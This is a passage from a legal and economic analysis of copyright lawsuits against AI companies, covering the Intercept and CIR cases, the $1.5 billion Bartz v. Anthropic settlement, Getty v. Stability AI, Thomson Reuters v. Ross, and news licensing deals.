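Judge Rakoff compared removing CMI to infringing copyright, because both interfere with an author's property and the law prohibits both to preserve the incentive to create new work. He therefore found the injury concrete even though this particular right dates only from 1998, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2025). His reasoning went further than the appeals court's later reasoning, because he treated the removal as an injury whether or not it involves making another copy.

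He also found that The Intercept had plausibly alleged that OpenAI had the intent and knowledge the statute requires. But he dismissed all its claims against Microsoft and its claim that OpenAI had distributed the stripped articles, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI must face part of Intercept lawsuit over AI training* (2025), leaving one claim against OpenAI.

### The Center for Investigative Reporting

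CIR, the nonprofit behind Mother Jones magazine and the radio programme Reveal, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2024. ABC News' *News nonprofit sues ChatGPT maker OpenAI and Microsoft for 'exploitative' copyright infringement* reported that CIR, like the Times, accused the companies of violating its copyrights. CIR could make that claim because it had registered some of its work. It also made a copyright management information (CMI) claim, which can cover the articles it had not registered.

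In April 2025 Judge Stein found that OpenAI had caused the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR) a concrete injury by removing copyright management information from its articles. He also allowed CIR's main infringement claims to proceed, but dismissed its claim that ChatGPT's summaries of its articles were unlawful abridgments, because the summaries shared only facts and ideas with the originals. OpenAI quotes that part of the ruling in its motion for summary judgment to argue that its models are allowed to tell users the news.

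CIR amended its complaint again in July 2026, according to MLex's *Center for Investigative Reporting files amended US complaint against OpenAI* (2026). The cases in which the parties have asked for summary judgment include CIR's and The Intercept's. Judge Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs on 6 November, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

### One law firm for three newsrooms

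The same Chicago firm, Loevy + Loevy, filed all three suits. It is best known for civil rights cases, in which lawyers often work for a share of the award. Its 2026 press release, *Digital Publishers The Intercept and The Center for Investigative Reporting Fight Back*, does not disclose what the newsrooms pay. They most likely pay a contingency fee and may also cover some expenses. None of the three could easily pay by the hour. When Raw Story sued, its founder, John Byrne, said it had spent "millions of dollars" on its work over 20 years, whereas the Times has spent $36.7 million on AI litigation in less than three years.

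The firm says registration rules had made infringement suits "economically prohibitive" for online publishers, even for CIR. It describes the fee as a tax on each work that creators must pay before they can enforce their rights. That complaint was fair before July 2024, but it is much weaker now that a site can register a month's news for about $95.

Using one firm lets the newsrooms share legal research and much of the drafting. The consolidated proceedings also give The Intercept and CIR access to evidence that larger publishers have paid to obtain. The newsrooms still face a much larger legal team. Matt Topic, who leads the litigation at Loevy + Loevy, counts six major law firms on the other side. OpenAI's *Brief of Defendants-Appellees* (2025) lists lawyers from four firms for the Raw Story appeal alone.

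### What they could recover

The newsrooms have a real chance of winning something, but their lawyers are taking a big risk. The table assumes that a firm spends $2 million on a newsroom's case in return for a third of any award, and that a win would bring damages for 5,000 articles. It shows how likely a win would have to be for the firm to break even on average.

| Award per article | Total award | Lawyers' third | Break-even chance |
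|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $12.5 million | $4.2 million | 48% |
| $25,000 | $125 million | $41.7 million | 5% |

If the court awards the minimum, the firm needs an almost even chance of winning to justify bringing a claim that courts have barely tested against AI companies. The case makes more financial sense if the court orders OpenAI to pay the firm's fees or if other publishers bear more of the costs. It makes much less if the court counts each dataset as one violation.

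OpenAI argues that the CMI claims fail even if the court accepts the publishers' account of the facts. Besides the Meta decision, it cites a February 2026 ruling by the same appeals court that later revived Raw Story's suit. That ruling upheld the dismissal of a photographer's CMI claims against the image library Shutterstock, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Revives Photographer's Shutterstock Suit For DMCA Safe Harbor Questions* (2026). Raw Story's victory therefore doesn't mean the court will favor the rest of its claim.

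OpenAI also says its products have hardly affected the two nonprofits. It reports that CIR's own expert analysis found verbatim copying at a rate of 0.000008%, and The Intercept's at 0.000002%. The rate for the Times and the Daily News papers was 0.00011%, roughly 14 times CIR's and 55 times The Intercept's. Such low rates make it harder to argue that the missing bylines help ChatGPT's users infringe, because users rarely receive the text, but they don't defeat a claim about what OpenAI removed before training. The newsrooms would do better to argue that the removal concealed OpenAI's own copying.

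Small newsrooms also have trouble measuring their losses. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, had too little data to study how individual users' visits to CIR and The Intercept changed after they started using ChatGPT, so he looked at the sites' overall traffic and found no effect. Outlets that small would have just as much difficulty proving that they had lost readers to ChatGPT, so an award that requires no proof of loss is especially important to them.

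The newsrooms say none of this makes the copying fair. In their joint brief, according to Loevy + Loevy, they argue that the New York appeals court has excused widespread copying of expressive works only where it helped people find those works. They say OpenAI and Microsoft copied whole articles to build products that replace them. If Judge Stein agrees, CIR could win damages for infringement of its registered articles, but both nonprofits would still have to prove what OpenAI intended and knew when it removed the CMI. If he rules that training was fair use, the CMI claims will probably fail along with the infringement claims over training.

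A settlement might pay sooner, but an AI company has little reason to offer much for unregistered articles while the CMI claim is so uncertain. Anthropic's settlement with book authors pays only for registered works. CIR is in the best position of the three because it has both kinds of claim. Raw Story has only the CMI claim, and Judge Stein could pause its case until he has ruled on the others, as he has done with several later suits.

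## The authors' class action against Anthropic

In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for copying books without permission. They sued on behalf of other copyright owners as well as themselves, and their lawyers would earn nothing unless they won. A year later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest settlement ever reached in a copyright class action.

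### From the complaint to the settlement

Anthropic built a digital library of books, partly from pirated copies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California said in its *Order on Fair Use* that Anthropic downloaded at least five million copies from the website Library Genesis (LibGen) in June 2021 and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) in July 2022, knowing that both collections were pirated. The company later bought print books and scanned them.

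On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled partly for each side. He found that training on books was "spectacularly" transformative and therefore fair use, as ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright* explains. He also found that scanning print books Anthropic had bought was fair use, because each digital copy replaced a print copy that the company discarded. But he held that fair use did not cover keeping pirated copies in a permanent library. Alsup did not decide whether a company may download a pirated book only for training, according to Barry Sookman's blog (2025).

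The ruling gave AI companies a useful precedent on training, but Anthropic still faced a trial over piracy, which Judge Alsup set for 1 December 2025.

On 17 July 2025 the judge certified a class of people and companies that owned rights in the books from LibGen and PiLiMi. The class claim covered the downloads, not the training. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide for writers, notes that his ruling on training therefore applies only to the three named authors. Anthropic asked the federal appeals court for California to review the certification. Both sides had filed their arguments there by the time they agreed to settle in August. The settlement spared the authors the risk that the appeals court would break up the class.

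Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic must pay and destroy the pirated files. The copyright owners give up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, but they can still sue over anything Claude's answers reproduce and over Anthropic's conduct since 25 August 2025.

The settlement is a poor guide to what a licence for AI training is worth, because Anthropic was paying to end a claim about piracy. Judge Alsup had already found training lawful, and Anthropic says it did not use the LibGen or PiLiMi collections to train any model it has released commercially.

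### What the owners and their lawyers received

The settlement covers 482,460 works, which comes to about $3,109 each before deductions. By April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3%. The first five rows below come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The novelist Courtney Milan calculated the net payment per work, leaving out interest on the fund. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduced the calculation.

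| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement | $1,500 million |
| Lawyers' fees | $101.6 million |
| Lawyers' expenses | $2.6 million |
| Reserve for running the settlement | $18.2 million |
| Awards to the three named plaintiffs, $15,000 each | $45,000 |
| Left for the owners | $1,377.5 million |
| Net payment per claimed work | $3,127 |

The net payment is slightly higher than the gross figure because the owners who filed claims also share the money for the 41,970 unclaimed works. If owners had claimed every work, the payment would have been about $2,855 per work.

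The lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund ($300 million), then reduced their request to 12.5% ($187.5 million). Judge Martínez-Olguín thought even the lower figure would be a windfall for the hours they had worked. She instead multiplied the value of their time at their normal rates, $27.1 million, by 3.75 to reward them for the result and the risk of earning nothing. The fee came to 6.8% of the fund, and owners received about $450 more per claimed work than they would have under the first request.

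The $27.1 million covers about 34,400 hours at an average of $788, including nearly 12,000 hours that the lawyers expected to work after December 2025. With expenses, the case will have cost about $29.7 million, not much less than the estimated $33 million for the Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. But all the deductions together reduced the payment for each claimed work by only $278. An author suing alone over one book could have won at most $150,000, far too little to justify spending even a small part of the $29.7 million.

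A law firm that expected a multiplier of 3.75 whenever it won could break even, apart from its expenses, by winning only 27% of such cases. It would also need enough money to fund years of unpaid work on the cases it lost.

Some of the money went to companies that could have paid for their own lawsuits. When a publisher still holds the rights to a trade or university press book, it usually splits the payment equally with the author, who receives about $1,564. Authors who have recovered their rights or self-published keep the full payment. Bloomsbury, a British publisher, had 14,087 titles in the settlement, and Writer Beware estimated its share at about $21 million. Many authors resented the split, but more than 170 publishers supplied information that helped the administrator find rights holders.

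Payment took longer than the lawsuit itself. Judge Martínez-Olguín awarded no fees to several law firms that had worked on the case without being appointed to represent the class. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reported in August 2026 that two firms were appealing. A class member also appealed over the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the lawyers' fees.

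The appeals did not prevent the first payments, which the administrator scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026. Each undisputed work brought $2,203.56, or about 70% of its total. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported that Milan had received her payment. The rest depends on Anthropic's final deposit, $450 million, which became due within 30 days of its stock market listing in November. Owners who disagree about how to divide the money for a book have to wait longer. If they cannot agree, a court-appointed official will decide, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

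### Why the class worked

For the case to proceed as a class action, the questions the members shared had to outweigh their differences. Every member complained that Anthropic had downloaded the same two collections of books, and Anthropic had no separate dealings with each author for a court to examine. The class claim did not cover training, so Judge Alsup did not have to decide whether one trial could measure how much Claude had harmed the market for hundreds of thousands of different books.

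The lawyers could also list the books. Judge Alsup limited the class to those with an ISBN or an ASIN, the identifying numbers used by the book trade and by Amazon, and the lawyers could match them to publishers' records and copyright registrations. Alsup refused to include a third pirate collection, Books3, from which Anthropic had downloaded 196,640 copies. The law firm Benesch explained that Books3 had more incomplete files and less information to identify titles and authors. Alsup also rejected a class for the books that Anthropic had bought and scanned.

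*Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), by the authors' organisation Authors Alliance, criticised the class despite these limits, arguing that Judge Alsup had passed over some of the hardest questions about who owns the rights in a book. Publishing contracts divide rights in many ways, and older ones may not mention digital copies. The settlement postponed much of this difficulty until the end, when co-owners had to agree on how to share a fixed payment.

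Anthropic stood to lose far more than it paid. The table shows the total damages at the statutory limits for the works on the final list.

| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The settlement was about four times the ordinary minimum award but only 2% of the maximum, and several class members objected that it was too low. Judge Martínez-Olguín answered that the authors could have lost at trial, and that a verdict of many billions might not have survived an appeal because courts have questioned whether such large statutory awards to a class are constitutional. But Anthropic could not count on a later court to overturn or reduce such a verdict, and the trial was less than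 four months away when the two sides reached their deal, so it had a strong reason to settle.

### Which books did not qualify

The list contains fewer than half a million works, although Anthropic downloaded at least seven million copies. Some of the copies were presumably duplicates, and many others lacked the necessary registration. A book qualified only if its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

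The requirement that a book be registered before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication reflects the rule on statutory damages. The five-year limit matters because courts presume that the facts in a registration made within five years of publication are correct, including the owner's name. Without that presumption, Anthropic could have demanded separate proof of ownership for each book.

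Many people thought the result was unfair. Eight Italian publishers were among those who asked Judge Martínez-Olguín to widen the class or the list, but she refused. She ruled that people outside the class had no standing to object, and that the settlement did not affect their rights. Authors Alliance observed in *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) that the most substantial objections had come from people outside the class.

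The owner of an unregistered book can therefore still register it and sue Anthropic, but the right is worth little without statutory damages, because the proven loss from one pirated copy might be no more than the price of an ebook. The Authors Guild says authors who relied on their publishers to register their books may have a claim for breach of contract. It reports that Macmillan offered to pay authors what they lost because the company had failed to register their books.

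Owners who qualified could leave the class and sue for more. By the deadline, 350 had done so, for 1,802 works. Those works could bring as much as $270 million at the maximum for wilful infringement, or $1.35 million at the ordinary minimum. Writer Beware reported in July 2026 that about 100 authors and publishers who had left the settlement had filed joined lawsuits. Owners who leave have to find lawyers willing to take the risk again for far fewer works.

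### Whether newspapers could do the same

AI companies mostly collected news articles from publishers' own websites. Newspapers therefore can't make the authors' strongest argument, that the company used pirated copies, because a page that a publisher shows to anyone for free is not pirated. Collecting the pages may still have been unlawful. Judge Alsup excused training on books that Anthropic had bought, whereas AI companies generally paid nothing for web pages and sometimes ignored terms of use that forbade copying. But a court would have to decide whether collecting the pages was unlawful, and the answer could differ between publishers because their terms and technical barriers differ. Without a separate claim about how the company got the articles, a news class would have to rely on the much harder claim that training on them was illegal.

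Web addresses may make the articles easier to identify than their lack of ISBNs suggests. Public archives such as Common Crawl record the address of each page they copy, and the local papers suing OpenAI have already searched two such datasets for text from their sites. A judge could in theory limit a class to registered articles whose addresses appear in a particular dataset, as Judge Alsup limited the authors' class to books from two libraries. The AI company's filtered data would then show which of those articles it kept.

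Ownership is harder to establish for news articles than for books. A newspaper's website carries work by freelancers and reports from news agencies, and hundreds of other sites may carry the same agency reports. Most books involve an author, a publisher and a contract worth keeping. A news publisher is less likely to have kept the contract for a freelance report on a council meeting ten years ago, and the sum at stake may be too small to justify looking for it.

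The registration rule would exclude most small papers. Richner Communications and its 34 co-plaintiffs say OpenAI and Microsoft took "hundreds of thousands" of their articles. At $3,000 each, 200,000 articles would bring $600 million. But 30 of the plaintiffs have listed no registered works. A class with the same limits as the authors' would leave them out unless they could show timely registrations, no matter how many of their articles OpenAI had copied.

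For online publishers that did register, the payment depends heavily on how a court counts works. At $3,000 per work, a site that publishes 50 articles a day would get $36,000 for a year's output if the court counted each monthly registration as one work, and about $55 million if it counted each article separately.

Whether a court counted monthly registrations or individual articles as works would also decide whether lawyers could afford to bring the case. California's federal courts usually start from a fee of 25% of the settlement fund in class actions, though they often go lower for very large settlements. At that rate, a fund would have to reach $108 million to pay for $27.1 million of legal work, with nothing extra for the lawyers' risk. That is about 36,000 works at $3,000 each. If each monthly registration counted as one work, about 3,000 news sites would have to register every month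 for a year to reach that number. Lawyers who could use evidence from the Times's case would need fewer hours, but they would still need either a very large class or a court willing to count individual articles.

### Whether paywalls could take the place of piracy

Newspapers might have a better case over articles that AI companies took from behind paywalls. Deliberately getting around a paywall is more like downloading from LibGen than reading a public page. If a judge accepted that comparison, he or she could hold that the company acquired its copies unlawfully, regardless of his or her view of training. Paywalls are already an issue in the Times's case because of records unsealed there.

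A paywall claim could also avoid the problem of registration, because courts have generally not required it for DMCA claims over getting around a technical barrier. The DMCA provides damages of $200 to $2,500 for each such act, so the minimum for 500,000 acts would be $100 million. But an AI company could argue that running one program against one site was a single act, no matter how many articles the program collected.

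Paywalls, however, differ. Some block the text until a reader logs in. Others send the whole article to the reader's browser and then hide it, or allow a few free articles a month. Many publishers also let search engines read the full text so that their articles appear in search results. A court might find that an AI company broke through a paywall that required a login, but was sent the text by a site that only hid it in the browser. The court would then have to examine each site separately. A class might still work if it covered only publishers that used the same system and the company had defeated that system in the same way.

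Such a class would also leave out many of the papers that most need a class action. A small local site that gives its articles away, because it relies on advertising or donations, has no paywall to get around. The publishers with the strongest paywalls tend to have paying subscribers, and so more money for lawyers.

### How news publishers have sued so far

In their best-known suits against AI companies, news publishers have sued in their own names rather than as representatives of a class. Columbia Journalism Review lists suits against Perplexity by Dow Jones and the New York Post and by the Japanese newspapers Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi. It also lists a suit by fourteen news and magazine publishers against the Canadian AI company Cohere, which failed to persuade a judge to dismiss it. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, took a different approach and sued Google under antitrust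 law.

The 35 owners of the nearly 400 local papers suing OpenAI and Microsoft are all named plaintiffs, not members of a class. They do not have to persuade a judge to certify a class, and each can decide whether to accept a settlement. But each has to find lawyers, sign the complaint and answer requests for evidence. In the Anthropic case, only the three authors who sued had to do this. Most of the others only had to fill in a claim form, and some could receive money because a co-owner of the copyright had filled one in.

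A class action would also help papers that have not yet sued. Under the Supreme Court's 1974 decision in *American Pipe & Construction v. Utah*, filing one pauses the time limit on the individual claims of everyone in the proposed class. If the judge refuses to certify the class, its members can still bring their own suits in the time that remains. A paper with six employees could use the pause to see how the Times's case turns out before paying for even a complaint.

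## Two large rights holders with different results: Getty Images and Thomson Reuters

Getty Images and Thomson Reuters could each pay their own lawyers, so neither needed a class action or a contingency fee. Each sued an AI developer smaller than itself. Getty lost nearly all of its case in London. Thomson Reuters won in the United States, but the company it sued had gone out of business four years before the first ruling on fair use.

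### Getty's suit against Stability AI

Getty licenses photographs and video to newspapers, advertisers and others, and owns the cheaper picture library iStock. In January 2023 it sued London-based Stability AI in the High Court in London. Getty accused Stability of training Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, on millions of photographs without a licence. Some of the generator's pictures carried garbled versions of Getty's watermark. In February 2023 Getty filed a second suit in federal court in Delaware, alleging that Stability had copied more than 12 million photographs.

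In May 2025, shortly before the London trial, Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, told CNBC that the company was spending millions of dollars on one court case. He said going to court was so expensive that Getty could not pursue even the infringements that occur in a single week. Getty's 2024 revenue was $939 million, about a third of the Times's 2025 revenue.

Peters gave no total, so his remark can't be compared with the Times's quarterly figures. He was also arguing in public that AI companies should pay for licences, which gave him a reason to stress the expense. But his point about the number of infringements holds whatever the case cost. A picture library that finds thousands of unlicensed copies has to choose which to sue over, and a case costing several million dollars makes sense only if the result will affect many others.

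### Why Getty dropped the training claim

UK copyright law covers copying that takes place in the UK. Stability said it had trained Stable Diffusion on computers in the United States, and in 2023 it asked the judge, Joanna Smith, to throw out the training claim for that reason. She refused in December because she thought Getty should be able to test the evidence at a trial. Stability's witnesses denied that anyone in Britain had done the training, but some public remarks by its founder suggested that developers there might have taken part.

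Getty spent another year and a half preparing for that trial, which opened on 9 June 2025. Later that month, in its closing arguments, it dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. It also dropped its claim over the pictures the model produced. By then, Stability had blocked the prompts Getty complained about, which gave Getty much of what it could have won.

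A poorer claimant would probably have given up long before the closing arguments. Getty could afford to continue, but the computers used for training were outside the UK, so the High Court never decided whether training on photographs without permission infringes UK copyright.

Getty also had trouble because it holds only exclusive licences to many of its pictures, while the photographers keep the copyright. It wanted one photographer's company to represent tens of thousands of others in the same position. The judge refused in January 2025, because nobody could tell who belonged to the group without first finding out whose pictures Stability had used. A news publisher with many freelancers could have the same problem.

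### What the High Court decided

Getty's remaining copyright claim was about the finished model. UK law lets a copyright owner sue a company that imports or distributes an "infringing copy" of a work. An imported item can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. People in Britain could download Stable Diffusion, so Getty argued that the model itself was an infringing copy.

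On 4 November 2025 the judge rejected that argument. She accepted that the law could apply to something intangible, such as a computer file. But she found that Stable Diffusion was not a copy of any of Getty's pictures, because the weights that make up the model (the numbers that training adjusts) had never stored or reproduced them.

A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society, holding that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics. The evidence was different, since GEMA had shown ChatGPT repeating lyrics almost word for word. Still, an AI company that won in London could not assume it would win on the same point in Germany.

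Getty did win a small part of its trade mark claim, because some early versions of Stable Diffusion produced pictures with recognisable Getty or iStock watermarks. The judge called the infringement historical and extremely limited.

Under England's loser-pays rule, a claimant that drops a claim normally has to cover the other side's reasonable costs of defending it. Getty therefore risked paying both sides' costs for its attempt to prove where the training took place. Judges can adjust the bill for the points each side won, and the trade mark ruling gave Getty an argument for a reduction.

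The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty would ask the judges to find Stability liable for copyright infringement. If they agree that the model is an infringing copy, a developer could no longer avoid UK copyright law just by training abroad and offering the model for download in Britain. The effect on ChatGPT would be less clear, because its users send questions to OpenAI's computers and never download the model. The appeal cannot settle whether training in the UK is lawful, because Getty gave up that claim.

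Geography also caused trouble for Getty's American suit, in which the two sides disputed for more than two years whether the Delaware court had authority over Stability, an English company. In August 2025 Getty withdrew the suit and filed a new one in San Francisco. The training took place in the United States, which ruined the London claim but helps Getty in the American case, because US law covers the copying itself. But Stability can argue fair use, a broader defence than any that UK law offers for commercial AI training.

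### Thomson Reuters and the headnotes

Thomson Reuters, which also owns the Reuters news agency, sells Westlaw, a database that lawyers use to search court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions. Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion, and a lawyer who clicks on a headnote goes to the passage it summarises. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the editors generally follow the court's language, but have to add enough context for someone who has not read the opinion and try to keep each headnote under 800 characters.

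Ross Intelligence, a start-up founded by three computer science students from the University of Toronto, wanted lawyers to be able to search by asking ordinary questions. Its program picked out relevant passages from about ten million court opinions and displayed them, but did not write answers of its own.

The program needed examples to learn which passages answered which questions. Ross asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to use Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused, according to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the drafters graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers.

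The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. For example, if a headnote stated that a landlord who accepts late rent for a year must give notice before evicting a tenant for paying late, a drafter could ask whether such a landlord must give notice. The "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore benefited from the editors' choice of passages as well as their wording.

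Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. The evidence was much easier to handle than in the Times's case, because a judge could compare the written memos with the headnotes. Ross's own expert said the questions based on 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, made the comparison himself and found the copying beyond reasonable dispute for 2,243 of the headnotes. On appeal, Ross no longer denied that LegalEase had copied headnotes or that Ross was responsible for LegalEase's work.

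### The ruling against fair use

In September 2023 Judge Bibas left most of the case, including fair use, to a jury. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), he then "studied the case materials more closely" and asked both sides to seek summary judgment again. On 11 February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters.

Writing for the District of Delaware, he found that two of the four fair use factors favoured Ross, because headnotes involve only modest creativity and Ross's customers never saw them. But he gave more weight to the other two, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. Ross had used the headnotes to build a rival to Westlaw, so he found the use commercial and not transformative. He also found that the copying could harm Westlaw and a potential market for selling headnotes as AI training data.

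A serious objection to the part about training data is that almost any unlicensed use causes market harm if the owner can count the licence fee it would have charged. The California judges who ruled on the authors' suits against Anthropic and Meta later that year both refused to count lost training fees for that reason. Thomson Reuters's argument that the two products competed was stronger. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped it would be a substitute, and some law firms switched.

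Ross appealed. Thomson Reuters (2025) argued in its brief that Ross had created a substitute for Westlaw, harmed the market for its training material and inhibited licensing. Ross relied on the same appeals court's April 2026 finding that a website probably made fair use by republishing building standards that had become part of the law. But at the June hearing, Ross conceded that "at some level" its product and Westlaw were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

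On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the ruling, in the first decision by a US appeals court on fair use and AI training. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The three judges found that the headnotes were original enough for copyright to protect. They also found that Ross's use of them was not fair use, because Ross meant to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

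Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The criticism has some merit, because an editor who must state a point of law accurately, briefly and mostly in the court's own language has few ways to word it. Thomson Reuters answers that its editors still choose which points to summarise and how much context to give.

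### How far the ruling helps other publishers

The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not Judge Stein in New York. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed three ways the case differs from those against OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta: Ross's program did not generate text, the headnotes were not very creative, and the two products competed more directly. Thomson Reuters itself had told the appeals court that "This is not a generative AI case" (Practice Source, *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*).

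Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, nevertheless argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the court's reasoning should worry companies that make generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected parties in other AI cases to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

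The ruling is useful to the Times because of the weight the court gave to competition. The unsealed messages in which OpenAI's head of ChatGPT called its products "largely substitutive" resemble the evidence that Ross hoped to replace Westlaw. But Ross trained its program for one task that Westlaw already performed, whereas people use ChatGPT for many things besides reading the news. OpenAI can therefore argue that its purpose was different, even if some of its answers compete with newspapers.

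Ross asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on 2 December 2026. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The justices accept only a small fraction of such requests.

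### What the lawsuit did to Ross

Ross shut down its platform in early 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued and before any of these rulings, citing the cost of the litigation (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). It had raised about $13 million from investors in total. Thomson Reuters had revenue of about $6 billion in 2020, or $16 million a day.

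Ross also said the lawsuit had prevented it from raising more money or finding a buyer. That is easy to believe, because investors would have known that much of their money might go to lawyers, and a buyer risked having to pay any damages. A lawsuit can therefore close a start-up well before legal bills use up its cash.

In its request for an appeal, ROSS Intelligence (2025) suggested that Thomson Reuters deliberately sued as the market "started to recognize ROSS's value". On this account, a dominant company used an expensive lawsuit to get rid of a better search tool. ROSS also said that it had used only about 21,000 of Westlaw's more than 28 million headnotes, or 0.076%, and that its answers contained no Westlaw content.

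Thomson Reuters says it was protecting work that its own editors had written. A spokesperson said after the appeal that respecting copyright "is essential for fostering innovation". Four judges have now found that the company had a legitimate claim. It also had a commercial reason to sue when it did, since a rival does more damage once it starts winning customers. The company could have had both motives, and the record does not show which mattered more.

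But the rulings came too late to affect what happened to Ross. In 2023, Judge Bibas still thought a jury would have to decide whether the copying was fair. Even if Ross had won in 2025, it would already have been closed for four years. A loser-pays rule would not have kept it open either, because Ross needed the money at the start of the case and a winner recovers its costs at the end.

A small defendant is in some ways worse off than a small publisher that sues. In the United States, a publisher that runs short of money can usually drop its case and lose little more than it has already spent. Ross could not drop the case Thomson Reuters had brought against it. It could settle, if Thomson Reuters offered acceptable terms, or keep paying lawyers while investors stayed away.

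Thomson Reuters is unlikely to recover its costs. If each of the 2,243 headnotes counted as a separate work, the minimum statutory award would be about $1.7 million, and the maximum without wilful infringement about $67 million. If the court treated Westlaw as one compilation, the award could not exceed $150,000 even for wilful copying. Ross probably has little money left to pay an award. The suit was still worth bringing because it protected Westlaw from Ross and from anyone else who might train a rival on the headnotes. Few newspapers have a single product valuable enough to justify a lawsuit that protects it but is unlikely to recover its costs.

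### What the richer side could and could not buy

The table compares Getty's London case with Thomson Reuters's.

| | Getty v. Stability AI | Thomson Reuters v. Ross |
|---|---|---|
| Where the copying took place | Outside the UK, as far as Getty could show | Not an obstacle to the US claim |
| What the owner could prove | Watermarks in some early pictures | Copying of 2,243 headnotes |
| Relative size | Getty had $939 million in revenue in 2024; Stability needed rescue funding that year | Thomson Reuters had about $6 billion in revenue in 2020; Ross had raised about $13 million in all |
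| Legal costs | The loser usually pays much of the winner's | Each side usually pays its own |
| Result | Getty lost on copyright and appealed | Thomson Reuters won and kept its win on appeal |

Both companies could afford to litigate until a ruling, which most publishers could not count on if they sued alone. Their results differed mainly because of the evidence. Thomson Reuters had memos that closely followed its headnotes, and it was suing a company that openly wanted to replace its product. Getty knew that Stability had used its pictures but could not show that the training took place in Britain.

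Both defendants kept fighting despite financial trouble. Stability was short of money in 2024, but it raised about $80 million from new investors and went on to win most of the London case. Ross's business failed, yet its legal defence has continued for almost six years since, and Faisal reports that it has a lawyer from Gibson Dunn, a large American firm. Insurers, outside investors or a law firm interested in a leading case can sometimes fund a defence after a company stops trading. The Times cannot expect a lawsuit to exhaust OpenAI or Microsoft as Thomson Reuters's suit exhausted Ross's business.

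Getty and Thomson Reuters have not settled the law by spending money on these cases. The Court of Appeal can overturn the ruling that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy. If the US Supreme Court agrees to hear Ross, which closed in 2021, it could overturn the most important appeal ruling that publishers have won on AI training.

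## Licensing while suing: the Times's deal with Amazon and News Corp's deals

The New York Times licenses its work to Amazon while it sues OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Amazon reportedly pays it $20 million to $25 million a year, so one year's payment roughly equals what Sulzberger said the paper had spent on litigation. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, has licensed its newspapers to OpenAI and Meta for reported sums that could reach $100 million a year. Two of its subsidiaries are suing Perplexity.

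### What Amazon pays for

The Times and Amazon announced their multiyear agreement on 29 May 2025. It was the paper's first agreement to license its content to an AI company, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). Amazon can use the Times's journalism and material from its cooking app and its sports site, The Athletic. It can show summaries and short excerpts in products such as the Alexa voice assistant and train its models on the text. The agreement excludes Wirecutter, the Times's product review site, which already had its own relationship with Amazon.

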